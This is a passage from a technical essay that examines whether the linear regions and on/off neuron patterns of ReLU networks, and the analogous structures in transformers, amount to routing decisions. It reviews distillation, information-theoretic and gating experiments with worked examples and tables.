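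They used 50 regimes for hourly bicycle rentals, 150 for California house prices and 30 for types of forest cover. For images, they used 10 each for MNIST and photographs of flowers, and 20 for CIFAR-10. For the three tabular datasets, the table compares REALM with the teacher and with a single linear model (logistic regression for forest cover, and linear regression with a penalty on large coefficients for the other two). The first two rows give the typical size of the error, so lower is better. The third gives the AUC, which measures how well a classifier ranks right answers above wrong ones and has a maximum of 1.

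| Dataset | One linear model | REALM | Teacher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bicycle rentals (error) | 203.5 | 142.3 | 89.5 |
| House prices (error) | 0.830 | 0.608 | 0.515 |
| Forest cover (AUC) | 0.937 | 0.963 | 0.995 |

REALM closed between 45% and 70% of the gap between a single linear model and the teacher. The student's scores were close to the teacher's (90.4, 0.525 and 0.991), so most of the remaining gap comes from replacing the student's regions with a few linear models. On MNIST, Cheng and colleagues report that REALM nearly matched the teacher.

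All these scores measure agreement with the correct answers, not with the teacher. Two models can have the same accuracy and make different mistakes, so the scores do not show that the student matches the teacher. On the flower photographs, the student had a higher AUC than the teacher, so it did not imitate the teacher perfectly.

The regimes also describe the student's patterns, not the teacher's. Two networks can compute the same function with different regions, as the two-neuron identity function shows, so a student can imitate its teacher well without switching where the teacher does. Cheng and colleagues also cluster patterns by which neurons are on, whereas the map test concerns the maps. *Intrinsic Information-Theoretic Analysis of ReLU Nets* comes closer to that test because it merges regions with nearly equal maps to estimate information.

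Some of the linear models differ sharply. In the model of house prices, the coefficient for the age of the houses was 0.74 in one regime and −0.33 in another. For one soil type in the forest data, the coefficients were 7.76 and −7.77. The map test is meant to detect such differences, but these values come from a single run, and if a soil type is rare within a regime, the data there hardly constrain its coefficient.

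### Compression and routing

A function can compress well into a few linear pieces even if it involves no choice between computations. For example, x² has no linear regions, yet four straight lines match it between 0 and 1 to within 0.008. A network that selects one of two inputs also compresses well, because two linear models reproduce it exactly when its selector is 0 or 1. Both readings therefore predict good compression.

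How the error falls as pieces are added is more informative. For the selecting network, one linear model fits badly, two fit perfectly, and a third doesn't improve the fit. For x², each doubling of the number of pieces cuts the largest error to a quarter, and no particular number of pieces stands out.

Cheng and colleagues varied the number of regimes from 5 to 200. For house prices and forest cover, the results kept improving up to 200, though only slightly at the last step for house prices. This resembles the curve more than the selector. For bicycle rentals, the best number was 10, which might reflect a few real groups. But the decline beyond 10 does not show that there are only ten groups, because each additional regime also leaves fewer examples for fitting each linear model. The tested numbers were also too far apart to locate a sudden improvement.

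Cheng and colleagues also replaced each linear model with a constant, such as the average outcome in its regime. Performance fell on all six datasets, so the regime alone does not determine the answer. They conclude that the regimes divide a nonlinear task into parts that linear models can handle. But replacing lines with constants also worsens the fit to a smooth curve. If x² between 0 and 1 is split into ten equal pieces, constants can miss it by up to 0.095, while straight lines joining points on the curve miss it by at most 0.0025.

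REALM can recover real regimes in at least one favourable case. Cheng and colleagues generated 2,000 points from a surface with five linear pieces and told the method to find five regimes. Its boundaries followed the true ones more closely than those of two earlier methods. On real data, nobody knows in advance how many regimes to look for, or whether a right number exists.

The clearest evidence about the role of the patterns comes from a variant that does not use them for new inputs. Cheng and colleagues trained a linear classifier to predict an input's regime from its features, let it choose the weights of the linear models, and refitted those models. The largest loss in performance was 1.6%, on the flower photographs. For house prices, the classifier reproduced the original regimes poorly, with an AUC of 0.738, yet the refitted model predicted prices slightly better than before. The original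 grouping of on/off patterns was therefore not essential to the compressed model's accuracy, as one would expect if the regimes mainly serve to place linear pieces along a curved function.

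## How much of the answer the on/off pattern carries

One can apply the information test by trying to recover the correct answer using only the record of which neurons in a network were on, without any of the numbers it computed. Srivastava, Masci and colleagues did this with image classifiers in *Understanding Locally Competitive Networks* (2014). They viewed a ReLU network as many overlapping subnetworks, one for each on/off pattern, and hypothesised that after training, similar inputs activate similar subnetworks.

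### Classifying images by their patterns

Srivastava and colleagues recorded the on/off states of the last hidden layer for each image. They classified a test image by a vote among the training images with the most similar states. On MNIST, a ReLU network misclassified 161 of the 10,000 test images, and the vote based on its patterns misclassified 158. They repeated the experiment with other networks, including maxout networks. Each maxout unit outputs the largest of a small group of pre-activations, and the pattern records which one was largest.

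| Images and network | Network's own error | Error of the vote on patterns |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST, ReLU | 1.6% | 1.6% |
| MNIST, maxout | 1.2% | 1.3% |
| CIFAR-10, maxout | 9.9% | 11.4% |
| CIFAR-100, maxout | 34.5% | 43.6% |
| ImageNet, first network | 19.2% | 29.2% |
| ImageNet, second network | 13.5% | 20.4% |

CIFAR-100 has small photographs in 100 classes, and ImageNet has larger ones in 1,000 classes. For ImageNet, an error means the right class was not among the top five guesses.

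A vote based on the layer's actual outputs is a fairer comparison than the network's own answers, because it uses the same kind of classifier. Its error was 9.6% on CIFAR-10 and 37.5% on CIFAR-100. Discarding the sizes of the outputs raised the error by 1.7 percentage points with ten classes and 6.1 with a hundred. The patterns kept most, but not all, of the information about the class.

However, the last hidden layer is a special case because only one affine map lies between it and the class scores, so the earlier layers must already have separated the classes. Its on/off pattern can be informative because it reflects that separation, even if the layer's own gates contribute little to it. Srivastava and colleagues noticed that some misclassified 4s had patterns like those of 9s, and inferred that the network had selected the wrong subnetwork. But the earlier layers may already have made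 these images resemble 9s, and the patterns may merely have reflected this.

As a control, they plotted the patterns of an untrained network, which had some visible structure in the first hidden layer but none in the last. They did not report the vote's accuracy with these patterns, so the table does not show how much of the accuracy comes from training.

They also argued that their codes are more than "a thresholding trick", because ReLU's threshold of zero plays a part in training. But they acknowledged that networks with smooth sigmoid units can also produce binary codes if one chooses a threshold after training. A binary code for finding similar images therefore doesn't require neurons that switch on and off.

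### Random gates with trained weights

In a ReLU neuron, the same weights determine whether the neuron is on and what it outputs. Fiat, Malach and Shalev-Shwartz (2019), in *Decoupling Gating from Linearity*, studied neurons with a separate set of weights for each job:

output = (w·x) if u·x ≥ 0, and 0 otherwise.

Here u controls the gate and w controls the size of the output. Gradient descent cannot train u because a small change in u almost never flips a gate, so the gradient is zero. Fiat and colleagues drew each u at random, kept it fixed, and trained only w.

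With k of these neurons in one hidden layer, the output is

g_1(w_1·x) + g_2(w_2·x) + … + g_k(w_k·x),

where the gates g_1 to g_k depend on the input but not on anything the network has learned. Finding the best w's is then ordinary linear regression on k copies of the input, some of which the gates set to zero.

They compared these networks with ReLU networks on several tasks. To memorise m random examples with d inputs each, both kinds needed roughly m/d neurons. In networks too small to memorise everything, doubling the number of neurons made up for the random gates. On MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, a similar collection of clothing images, the ReLU networks did slightly better. Neither kind did better than chance at telling whether a list of 100 signs contained an even number of minuses.

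Random gates did nearly as well as trained ones on two standard image tasks. This favours the continuous reading for such shallow networks, because gates that never depended on the data cannot be learned decisions. Fiat and colleagues also prove that if training barely moves a wide ReLU network's weights, a network with random gates can do almost as well. They do not claim that the two networks are equivalent, and their analysis does not cover deeper networks.

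Their networks also show that a jump in the output is not enough to make a boundary a decision, because their outputs can jump at boundaries whose positions are random. Since u and w differ, w·x is usually not zero where the gate switches, so the output can jump there. With u = (1, 0) and w = (0, 1), for example, a neuron's output jumps from 0 to 1 as the input crosses (0, 1) from left to right.

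### Neural path features

For deep networks, Lakshminarayanan and Singh (2020) gave learned gates a much larger role. Their neural path features rearrange the sum over paths. *Tapping into the Black Box* (Satkiewicz, 2025) writes the same kind of rearrangement using two lists, each with one entry per path. The entry in the first list is the input coordinate where the path starts, multiplied by all the gates along the path. The entry in the second list is the product of the weights along the path. Multiplying matching entries and adding the results gives the network's output.

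For the exclusive-or network f = h1 + h2 − 2g, the list of path weights is (1, 1, −2, −2, 2), where the last entry belongs to the path that starts at the bias of g. The other list gives the input to each path, or zero if a gate on the path is off. It is (0.9, 0.9, 0.9, 0.9, 1) at the input (0.9, 0.9) and (0.45, 0.45, 0, 0, 0) at (0.45, 0.45). The gates are the network's only source of nonlinearity.

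This separation suggests an experiment: keeping a trained network's gates, discarding its weights, and training new ones. If the new weights recover the old accuracy, the gates must contain what the network needed. Satkiewicz reports that Lakshminarayanan and Singh argue that "almost all the information learnt" by a ReLU network is "stored in the gates" and that adapting the gates during training is the key to generalisation (good performance on new inputs).

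This is consistent with the random-gate results. Memorising random examples only requires enough different regions, but generalising from difficult images may require regions in useful places. Fiat and colleagues' image tasks were easy enough for random regions to do almost as well.

Even complete success with kept gates would not show whether the original network used the information in them. For example, the two-neuron network ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x) computes the identity function. A new network with the same gates but retrained weights can use one slope for positive x and another for negative x, so it can learn the absolute value of x. It gets the sign of x from the gates, although the original network did not use that information. Measuring how much of the information in the gates came from training would require repeating the experiment with the gates of an untrained network.

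Satkiewicz also describes a design by Yadav and co-authors (2024) in which a separate linear model computes the gates with its own weights. These networks kept much of the performance of standard ones. Because each gate switches at a flat boundary in the input space, much of that performance evidently does not depend on boundaries that bend.

### A different code for every example

*Neural networks behave as hash encoders* (2021) reported two properties of the on/off patterns in several kinds of deep network. Almost every region contained at most one training example, so each example's pattern was nearly unique to it, like the hash codes that computers use to look up stored items. Simple methods, including nearest neighbours and logistic regression, could classify both training and test inputs from these patterns with "fairly good performance". Both properties varied with network size, length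 of training and the amount of training data.

If almost every training example has its own pattern, a new input will rarely match any of them exactly. The classifiers must therefore rely on similarity between patterns, measured, for example, by the number of neurons on which two inputs differ. This similarity is a matter of degree and behaves like a rough measure of distance, so it offers little support for the view that each pattern stands for a rule. Many examples could still share the states of a few important neurons, but the uniqueness of whole patterns is no evidence for or against that.

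### Information in the region and in the representation

*Intrinsic Information-Theoretic Analysis of ReLU Nets* measures in bits how informative regions are. The entropy H(Y) is the uncertainty about the label Y before one sees the input. For ten equally common digits, it is log2(10), or about 3.32 bits. The mutual information I(Y;P) is how much learning the region P reduces this uncertainty on average. Here P is the on/off pattern of all neurons up to and including some hidden layer, and T is the list of that layer's outputs.

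The chain rule for information allows one to learn P and T in either order:

I(Y;P,T) = I(Y;P) + I(Y;T|P)

I(Y;P,T) = I(Y;T) + I(Y;P|T)

The vertical bar means "given". For example, I(Y;T|P) is the information that T adds once P is known. Both lines equal the same total, so

I(Y;T) = I(Y;P) + I(Y;T|P) − I(Y;P|T).

The paper calls the terms on the right-hand side "routing information", "within-region information" and "routing loss". The loss exists because T does not always determine P. An earlier layer can map two regions to the same outputs, and then T alone is not enough to tell which region the input came from. The first hidden layer has no routing loss, because the pattern is just which of its outputs are positive.

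The fold from the previous section shows how the terms behave. Suppose x is spread evenly between 0 and 1. The first layer computes h1 = ReLU(x) and h2 = ReLU(x − 1/2). The second layer computes T = ReLU(2·h1 − 4·h2), which rises from 0 to 1 at x = 1/2 and then falls back to 0. There are two regions, one on each side of 1/2. The next table gives the terms, in bits, for two labels.

| Label to predict | Routing information | Within-region information | Routing loss | Information in T |
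|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is x above 1/2? | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Is x between 1/4 and 3/4? | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The region determines the first label, but T does not, because the fold gives x and 1 − x the same output. The region gives no information about the second label, which is yes exactly when T exceeds 1/2. The network still needs h2 to switch in the second case, because otherwise T would keep rising and no single threshold would pick out the middle of the interval. So a region can be uninformative about the answer even if the network needs the boundary to compute it.

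### Estimating the information by counting

Of the terms in the decomposition, the paper estimates only I(Y;P) directly, because regions and labels are both discrete and one can count them. Let N be the number of inputs, n_y the number with label y, n_p the number in region p, and n_yp the number with both. The estimate is

Σ (n_yp/N) · log2( n_yp·N / (n_y·n_p) ),

summed over all combinations of label and region that occur.

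The paper applied this to small networks on inputs held out from training. The three datasets were two-dimensional points in seven classes, breast cancer diagnoses, and MNIST images reduced to ten numbers each by principal component analysis, a standard compression method. Across 75 networks, the estimates had correlations of 0.89 to 0.92 with those of three established methods. Those methods estimate the information in T, which need not equal the information in P, so the paper treats the agreement only as a consistency check.

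In MNIST networks with five or seven neurons per layer, the region's on/off pattern carried about 0.95 bits of information about the digit after one layer and about 2.0 bits after three. A nearest-neighbour estimate of the information in T stayed at 2.7 to 2.8 bits in every layer. The difference implies that T contained information about the digit that the pattern lacked, although the nearest-neighbour method may overestimate somewhat.

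The paper interprets the narrowing gap as a sign that regions separate the classes better with depth. However, the information in P cannot fall with depth, because the pattern after each layer includes the patterns from all earlier layers. Even adding a layer of random neurons would raise the estimate or leave it unchanged. The rise is therefore weak evidence that deeper layers have learned to separate the classes.

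### When every input has its own region

Counting fails when the regions are too small. If each input is alone in its region, every n_p and n_yp is 1, and each input contributes (1/N)·log2(N/n_y). These contributions add up to H(Y), the largest possible value. This happens with any labels, even random ones, because an input's region then identifies which of the N inputs it is.

The paper monitors this problem with occupancy, which is the number of regions that contain data divided by the number of inputs. An occupancy of 1 means that every input has its own region. Three-layer networks had the following occupancies on MNIST images that were each reduced to ten numbers.

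| Neurons per layer | Occupancy |
|---|---|
| 7 | 0.122 |
| 15 | 0.743 |
| 25 | 0.954 |
| 50 | 0.998 |

So 150 neurons were enough to give nearly all of 10,000 images their own regions, which agrees with *Neural networks behave as hash encoders*. GPT-2 Small has 3,072 neurons in each MLP layer, so a test based on its full patterns would probably have the same problem.

Standard statistical corrections did not help. Where occupancy exceeded 0.9, one of them produced negative values, averaging −2.5 bits, although mutual information cannot be negative. Three others moved the estimate by less than 0.07 bits on average, so it stayed close to its ceiling. Repeating the experiment did not reveal the problem either, because results varied less between training runs at high occupancy, where the estimate was least meaningful, than at low occupancy.

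Nearest-neighbour votes do not saturate in this way, because they have to predict labels for new images, and a unique but otherwise arbitrary code would fail at that. But this advantage comes from comparing patterns by similarity, so a successful vote cannot show that the exact region matters.

### Merging regions with similar maps

To reduce saturation, the paper merges regions that apply nearly the same linear map up to the layer in question. For two regions with matrices A and B, it computes

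‖A − B‖ / [ (‖A‖ + ‖B‖)/2 ],

where ‖·‖ is the Frobenius norm. This ratio is 0 for identical matrices and at most 2. The regions merge if the ratio is below a chosen tolerance and the same neurons are on in the last layer considered. Their constants can differ. Merging can only lower the true information, since it discards the distinction between the merged regions.

With a tolerance of 0.5 and at least ten input numbers, merging brought the estimate for MNIST networks with 15 neurons per layer to 0.27–0.43 bits below the ceiling. The gap was at most 0.07 bits with 25 neurons per layer and at most 0.004 bits with 50. The paper concludes that nearly every region in the widest networks had a distinct linear map.

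This also bears on the map test, since it counts against the idea that a few maps serve most inputs. But the merging rule keeps two regions separate if they differ in a single last-layer neuron, however little that neuron affects the answer. That layer has 50 neurons, so perhaps few inputs share its whole pattern. Comparing the maps from the input to the final scores would avoid this problem.

Successful merging would not show that the groups are real either. In the approximation to x² with ten pieces, the slopes run evenly from 0.1 to 1.9. Merging them in order with a tolerance of 0.3 produces six groups, because the ratio measures relative differences and the steeper slopes are relatively close together. The groups come from the tolerance, not from gaps between the slopes. The paper's merged estimates similarly changed by up to 0.3 bits as the tolerance went from 0.3 to 0.5.

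### Training with shuffled labels

The paper's most revealing experiment is a control that trained networks on the seven-class points with randomly shuffled training labels, so that they could not learn the true classes. It measured how much the regions revealed about the true classes of held-out points. The maximum was 2.639 bits. The narrow network had three layers of five neurons, the wide one had three layers of 25, and the merged estimates used a tolerance of 0.3.

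| Network and training labels | Accuracy on true labels | Information, bits | After merging, bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow, correct | 97.9% | 1.949 | 1.829 |
| Narrow, shuffled | 19.6% | 1.411 | 1.096 |
| Wide, correct | 99.5% | 2.535 | 2.362 |
| Wide, shuffled | 15.9% | 2.433 | 2.329 |

The wide network with shuffled labels was about as accurate as guessing one of the four largest classes, each of which makes up a fifth of the points. Its regions still contained 92% of the maximum information about the true classes. Its occupancy was 0.245, or about four points per region on average, which is far from the extreme of every point having its own region.

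This is because the classes occupy coherent areas of the plane, such as crescents, rings and blobs, so any sufficiently fine division will have cells that each contain mostly one class. A person with enough labelled points could therefore find the main class in each cell, even though the network never learned the classes. The same should apply to any data in which nearby inputs usually have the same label.

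For the narrow network, the correct labels added 0.54 bits, and merging increased this difference to 0.73, so training did make its regions more informative. For the wide network, the difference was only 0.10 bits before merging and 0.03 after it. The two values being compared were already close to the maximum, so the measure could hardly detect an effect of training on where the boundaries went, and the small difference doesn't show that the effect was small.

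A similar effect could explain the meaningful clusters that Black and colleagues found among the binary patterns of GPT-2 Small. The control also suggests that a routing claim is easier to test with a few neurons than with thousands, because a difference is more likely to appear with fewer neurons.

### Softening the gates

Another way to test the importance of exact on/off states is to blur them. Satkiewicz does this when computing explanations of image classifiers. The network first processes an image normally. To find how each pixel affects a class score, one then works backwards through the network. In an ordinary gradient, each neuron passes the signal on if it was on and blocks it if it was off. Satkiewicz instead multiplies the signal by a number between 0 and 1,

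1/(1 + e^(−z/0.3)),

where z is the neuron's pre-activation. The result is called an excitation pullback.

A neuron with a pre-activation of 1.5 gets a factor of 0.99, and one at −1.5 gets 0.01, so strongly on and strongly off neurons behave almost as before. But at 0.1 and −0.1 the factors are 0.58 and 0.42, so the method treats a neuron that is barely on almost like one that is barely off.

In the exclusive-or network, the difference is largest near the boundary of g. The ordinary gradient is (1, 1) at (0.49, 0.49) and (−1, −1) at (0.51, 0.51). With softened gates, the factor for h1 and h2 at the first point is about 0.84, and it applies to both the direct path and the path through g. The factor for g is about 0.483, so each component is 0.84·(1 − 2·0.483), or about 0.03. At the second point, each component is about −0.03. These values are small because the output is near its peak at both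 points. The hard gates give the exact slope of each piece, while the softened gates describe the function's shape over a slightly larger area.

Satkiewicz tested the method on three ReLU classifiers trained on ImageNet: ResNet50, VGG11 and DenseNet121. Ordinary gradients looked mostly like noise, while excitation pullbacks showed recognisable features of the class. Changing an image in small steps along the pullback for another class also made features of that class appear. One setting worked for all three networks, and the pictures looked similar when the constant 0.3 was replaced by values from about 0.15 to 0.5. Good results were harder to get with a newer set of ResNet50 weights.

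Softening the gates improved the explanations, but it should have made them worse if the exact state of every gate carried the decision. This suggests that much of what happens at individual region boundaries is local noise, and that a pre-activation's distance from zero matters. Both points count against treating each boundary as a decision.

This does not count against discrete structure at a larger scale. Satkiewicz hypothesizes that each input has a fixed set of open paths, with every path either in the set or out of it. The set emerges early in training, and the network's actual gates only approximate it. Srivastava and colleagues had earlier made a compatible observation in an MNIST network. Between successive passes through the training data, the average unit at first changed state for up to 20% of the images, but this fell below 5% after about three passes. However, stable gates are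 not necessarily meaningful, since Fiat and colleagues used random gates that never changed.

The evidence for excitation pullbacks is also entirely visual. The softened gates are used only to compute the explanation, and the classifier still uses hard gates to produce its answer. Averaging over nearby slopes could make a picture clearer without revealing anything about how the network decides. A stronger test would be to run the network forwards with softened gates and measure how many answers change.

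### Which information a routing claim needs

A network can route perfectly even when its on/off patterns carry no information about its answer. The earlier network returns a when its selector s is 1 and b when s is 0. Suppose both settings are equally common, a and b are independent and uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, and the label is whether the output exceeds 1/2. The label is then "yes" half the time under each pattern, so I(Y;P) is zero. But the pattern still gives a full bit of information about s, which determines whether the network returns a or b.

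To test a routing claim, researchers should measure how much information the on/off pattern carries about the condition that supposedly controls the routing. In some claims that condition is the correct answer to the task, and in others it is a property such as whether a token needs more processing. The test can refute a claim that specifies both the condition and the neurons involved. If the states of those neurons are independent of the condition on real data, they cannot select a computation according to it, unless they respond to it only in combination with something else.

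A positive result is weaker evidence, because information in the gates can be a by-product of where the input lies or of what earlier layers computed. A pattern more informative than a control network's shows that training made the information available in the gates, but does not show that the network uses it to select a computation.

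## Whether transformers are piecewise affine

Every layer of a ReLU network is piecewise affine, so the whole network is too. A transformer block contains three operations that are not piecewise affine: attention, normalisation and a smooth activation function. In many recent models, the MLP layer also multiplies two functions of its input.

### Where the exact description fails

Attention computes three vectors from the vector x_i at each position i: a query q_i = W_Q x_i, a key k_i = W_K x_i and a value v_i = W_V x_i. Its output at position i is

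z_i = Σ_j p_ij v_j, with p_ij = exp(q_i·k_j/√d_k) / Σ_l exp(q_i·k_l/√d_k),

where j and l run over the positions up to i and d_k is the length of a key. The function that turns the scores q_i·k_j/√d_k into positive weights that add up to 1 is called softmax. Removing it would not make attention affine, because each score is a product of two linear functions of the input, and the weight then multiplies a third.

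Suppose each token is a single number and the query, key and value matrices all equal 1. If the first token is x and the second is 1, the output at the second position is (x·e^x + e)/(e^x + e). This is 0.86 at x = −2, 0.73 at x = 0, 1 at x = 1 and 2.76 at x = 3. The graph falls and then rises, and no part of it is a straight line.

In *The Topos of Transformer Networks*, Villani and McBurney (2024) describe attention as computing the weights of a linear map from the input, then applying that map to the same input. The input to a ReLU layer also determines which map is applied, but n neurons allow at most 2^n maps, whereas attention allows a continuous range. Villani and McBurney place transformers outside the category of piecewise-linear functions, in a larger one with a richer internal logic, and suggest that transformers are "higher-order reasoners". But their result classifies the functions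 that an architecture can compute and does not show how a trained model reasons.

Layer normalisation divides a vector by a measure of its own scale:

LayerNorm(x) = γ ⊙ (x − μ)/√(σ² + ε) + β.

Here μ and σ² are the mean and variance of the entries of x, γ and β are learned vectors, ε is a tiny constant, and ⊙ multiplies vectors entry by entry. Many newer models use RMSNorm, which does not subtract the mean and divides x by r(x), the square root of the average squared entry. For the vector (t, 1), the first entry of x/r(x) is 1 at t = 1, 1.26 at t = 2 and 1.34 at t = 3, so equal steps in t change this entry less and less.

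Normalisation also changes the shape of region boundaries. A neuron that receives x/r(x) has the pre-activation w·x/r(x) + b, which is zero where w·x = −b·r(x). Since r(x) is proportional to the length of x, this boundary is a cone with its tip at the origin, unless b is zero, in which case it is flat. One side of the cone is not convex, so the proof that regions are convex does not apply to regions in the space of x, the vector before normalisation.

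GELU(z) = z·Φ(z), where Φ is the standard normal cumulative distribution function. The second derivative of GELU is φ(z)(2 − z²), where φ is the standard normal density. This is zero only at z = ±√2, so GELU's graph has no straight stretch either. GPT-2's MLP layers use GELU, so strictly speaking they have no linear regions.

Gated units depart further from the ReLU picture. The SwiGLU layers of Llama 3, a family of language models from Meta, compute

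SwiGLU(x) = Swish(Wx) ⊙ (Zx), with Swish(z) = z/(1 + e^(−z)),

where W and Z are two weight matrices. GELU is at least nearly linear far from zero, but this product is nearly quadratic there. If an entry of Wx and the matching entry of Zx are both 10, the output is about 100, and if both are 20, it is about 400. Replacing Swish with ReLU would give each neuron a sharp boundary, but its output on the "on" side would still be quadratic. The entry of Zx can also change sign while the gate stays open, which reverses the neuron's output. An on/off pattern based on Wx alone does not record this.

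### Holding attention and normalisation fixed

One way to make a transformer with ReLU neurons exactly piecewise affine in its token vectors is to run it on an input, record its attention weights and normalisation scales, and hold them constant. Attention then becomes a fixed weighted sum of values, normalisation becomes affine, and only the neurons create boundaries. In *Large Language Models are Locally Linear Mappings*, Golden (2025) traces this treatment of attention to 2021 work by Elhage and co-authors on transformers without MLP layers.

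The frozen model gives the right output for the recorded input but can mispredict the effect of even a tiny change. In the example with single-number tokens, the first token's attention weight is 0.12 at x = −1, so the frozen model predicts that the output rises by 0.12 for each unit of x. The real output falls at a rate of 0.09, because raising x also moves attention towards the first token, whose value is lower.

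A claim about a single MLP layer does not need this repair, because one can treat the vector that the layer receives after normalisation as the input. A ReLU MLP is an exactly piecewise affine function of that vector, however attention produced it. GPT-2's MLP layers are not piecewise affine only because GELU is smooth. However, regions defined this way describe only the layer, and their boundaries may be curved when traced back to the tokens.

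### An input of one token

With only one token, softmax has a single score s and gives it the weight e^s/e^s = 1. Ma and Wolfinger (2026), in *Laguerre Geometry for Interpreting Large Language Models*, use this to prove that a transformer with piecewise-linear activations divides its input space, and the space at every layer, into piecewise-linear regions. In their theorem each block applies two functions in turn:

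A(x) = x + W_O W_V x

M(x) = x + MLP(x)

The matrix W_O maps the values back to the residual stream. The first function is linear. The second, M, is piecewise affine because if the MLP computes Bx + c in some region, M computes (B + I)x + c there, where I is the identity matrix. Composing such functions gives another piecewise affine function.

These equations leave out normalisation. Ma and Wolfinger remark that RMSNorm is not affine but only rescales each vector along its own direction, so it preserves the vector's assignment to the regions that earlier layers created. The remark is correct, but it does not extend the theorem to models with RMSNorm, because the map inside an earlier region stops being affine once its output passes through RMSNorm. The next block then receives the sum of an unnormalised vector and a function of the normalised one, so its boundaries are generally curved when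 traced back to the input.

The theorem also has little bearing on actual one-token texts, because it concerns the space between the inputs they produce. GPT-2 has a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, so there are only about 50,000 such inputs, and some piecewise affine function passes through any finite set of points.

To cover smooth activations, Ma and Wolfinger replace each one with a ReLU network that keeps the model's output within a small distance ε of the original on a chosen dataset. The model's answers stay the same if ε is less than half the gap between the two highest scores. But the regions then depend on the approximation. ReLU itself approximates GELU with two pieces and an error of at most 0.17, which gives a neuron one boundary. Using a hundred pieces of width 0.1 between −5 and 5 reduces the error in that range to at most 0.001, but gives the same neuron about a hundred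 boundaries. As with the approximations to x², the boundaries depend on the chosen accuracy, so they are poor candidates for decisions made by the model.

Ma and Wolfinger also label each region with the token the model would predict from it. One region can contain inputs with different answers, as in the exclusive-or network, so this labeling works only if the decision boundaries divide the regions further. The boundaries do so in the two-dimensional example that Ma and Wolfinger plot.

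### Attention that picks a winner

In *Geometric Capacity of Transformers*, Su and Liu (2026) make attention discrete by letting a temperature τ approach zero. They divide the scores q·k_j by τ before applying softmax, so standard attention has τ = √d_k. In the limit, the highest-scoring position receives all the weight.

If the keys are fixed, position j wins for the queries q that satisfy q·k_j ≥ q·k_l for every other position l. These inequalities are linear in q, so the winning areas are convex polyhedra. They form a power diagram, a division of space that assigns q to the key with the smallest value of

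‖q − k_j‖² − ‖k_j‖².

Within each area the attention output is the constant vector v_j.

The boundaries between these areas are routing ties, where two positions share the highest score. In the limit, the attention output jumps at a tie from one value vector to another, unlike the output at a ReLU boundary. The output of a mixture-of-experts layer can jump in the same way. A longer text creates more possible ties without adding neurons. Ties between lower scores are not boundaries, because they don't change which position scores highest. With three keys, for example, there can be six rankings but only three possible highest-scoring positions.

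Su and Liu then bound the number of regions in a transformer of this kind with N positions, H heads per layer (separate copies of attention that run in parallel), L layers and a residual stream of length D. If everything except N is fixed, the largest possible number of regions grows in proportion to

N^(min(H, D − 1)·L).

GPT-2 Small has 12 heads, 12 layers and vectors of length 768, so the exponent is 144. At its maximum of 1,024 tokens, N^144 is about 10^433. The proof that this growth rate is attainable uses weights that make attention move many small areas to the same place and make the MLP stretch the result so that the next layer can repeat the process. Trained ReLU networks showed no sign of this kind of folding, so the bound can't be used to estimate how many regions a trained transformer has.

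The count also applies to a simplified model with ReLU neurons and no normalisation, in which only one token's vector varies while the keys of the context stay fixed. If all the tokens vary, the comparisons between scores are generally quadratic in the input, so the boundaries need not be flat. Su and Liu also use an auxiliary version of attention, which they distinguish from standard attention, to give the output a nontrivial piecewise affine form. In this version, the values change exponentially as the temperature falls.

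At ordinary temperatures the winner is the same as in the limit, because softmax preserves the order of the scores. How far the output resembles the winner's value depends on the lead. If the winner leads every other position by at least δ, Su and Liu prove that the output differs from v_j by at most

R·(N − 1)·e^(−δ/τ),

where R is the largest distance between v_j and another value. In terms of the scaled scores, for which τ is 1, a text of 1,000 tokens needs a lead of about 11.5 before this bound falls to 1% of R. If the winner leads each of the 999 other positions by 5, it can still receive only 13% of the weight. Every query outside a tie has a winner, but the winner does not necessarily supply most of the output, and Su and Liu are explicit that attention at any positive temperature is not piecewise affine.

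Ma and Wolfinger show that the final scoring layer of a language model divides its own input space into polyhedra. These form a power diagram, with one cell for each token that can have the highest score. This holds exactly, without taking a limit, even if every earlier layer is smooth. But the edges of these cells are decision boundaries, not region boundaries.

### Belonging partly to a region

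One can also soften the regions instead of sharpening the smooth parts. In *From Hard to Soft*, Balestriero and Baraniuk (2018) extended their spline theory to smooth activations by treating the pieces of a spline as components of a Gaussian mixture, a statistical model in which each data point comes from one of several normal distributions. A ReLU neuron applies the affine function of the most probable component. The soft version averages the affine functions, weighting each by its component's probability.

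For a ReLU neuron the two functions are 0 and z. The probability of the "on" component is

e^z/(e^0 + e^z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)),

and the average is z times this probability, which is Swish. Balestriero and Baraniuk then add a parameter β between 0 and 1 that replaces z in the probability with z·β/(1 − β). At β = 1/2 the result is the function above. As β approaches 1, it becomes ReLU, and at β = 0 it is z/2, which is linear. The difference between a switch and a straight line is therefore a matter of degree in this family.

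GELU fits into it almost exactly, because Φ(z) is always within 0.01 of 1/(1 + e^(−1.702z)), which corresponds to a β of about 0.63. GELU also has a simpler interpretation, because Φ(z) is the probability that z plus standard normal noise is positive. A GELU neuron's output, zΦ(z), is therefore the average output of a neuron that passes on z unchanged but has a randomly shifted switching point.

A layer of soft neurons outputs a weighted average of the affine outputs that all its possible on/off patterns would give. Suppose the layer has two neurons, with gates of 0.9 and 0.2. The pattern 10 (first neuron on, second off) then has a weight of 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72, 11 has 0.18, 00 has 0.08 and 01 has 0.02.

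In a layer as wide as GPT-2 Small's, no single pattern dominates even if every neuron is almost fully on or off. If each of the 3,072 gates is either 0.99 or 0.01, the most probable pattern has a weight of 0.99^3072, or about 4 × 10⁻¹⁴. The patterns with most of the weight differ from one another in only a few dozen neurons and can give very similar outputs, so the layer's behaviour is not vague. But the exact pattern of the whole layer is the wrong unit for a routing claim about GPT-2. A claim about a few neurons, or about groups of similar patterns, does not have this problem.

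The probabilities reinterpret the activation function and do not measure real uncertainty. In Balestriero and Baraniuk's basic model, each neuron's mixture generates the layer's whole input, independently of the other neurons' mixtures. Their joint model for a layer is easy to compute with when different neurons' weight vectors are orthogonal. Neither condition describes how GPT-2's inputs arise.

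### How switch-like GELU is

The table gives GELU's gate Φ(z), its output and its slope. For ReLU, the gate and the slope are always equal.

| Pre-activation z | Gate | Output | Slope |
|---|---|---|---|
| −3 | 0.001 | −0.004 | −0.01 |
| −1.645 | 0.05 | −0.08 | −0.12 |
| −0.5 | 0.31 | −0.15 | 0.13 |
| 0 | 0.50 | 0 | 0.50 |
| 0.5 | 0.69 | 0.35 | 0.87 |
| 1.645 | 0.95 | 1.56 | 1.12 |
| 3 | 0.999 | 2.996 | 1.01 |

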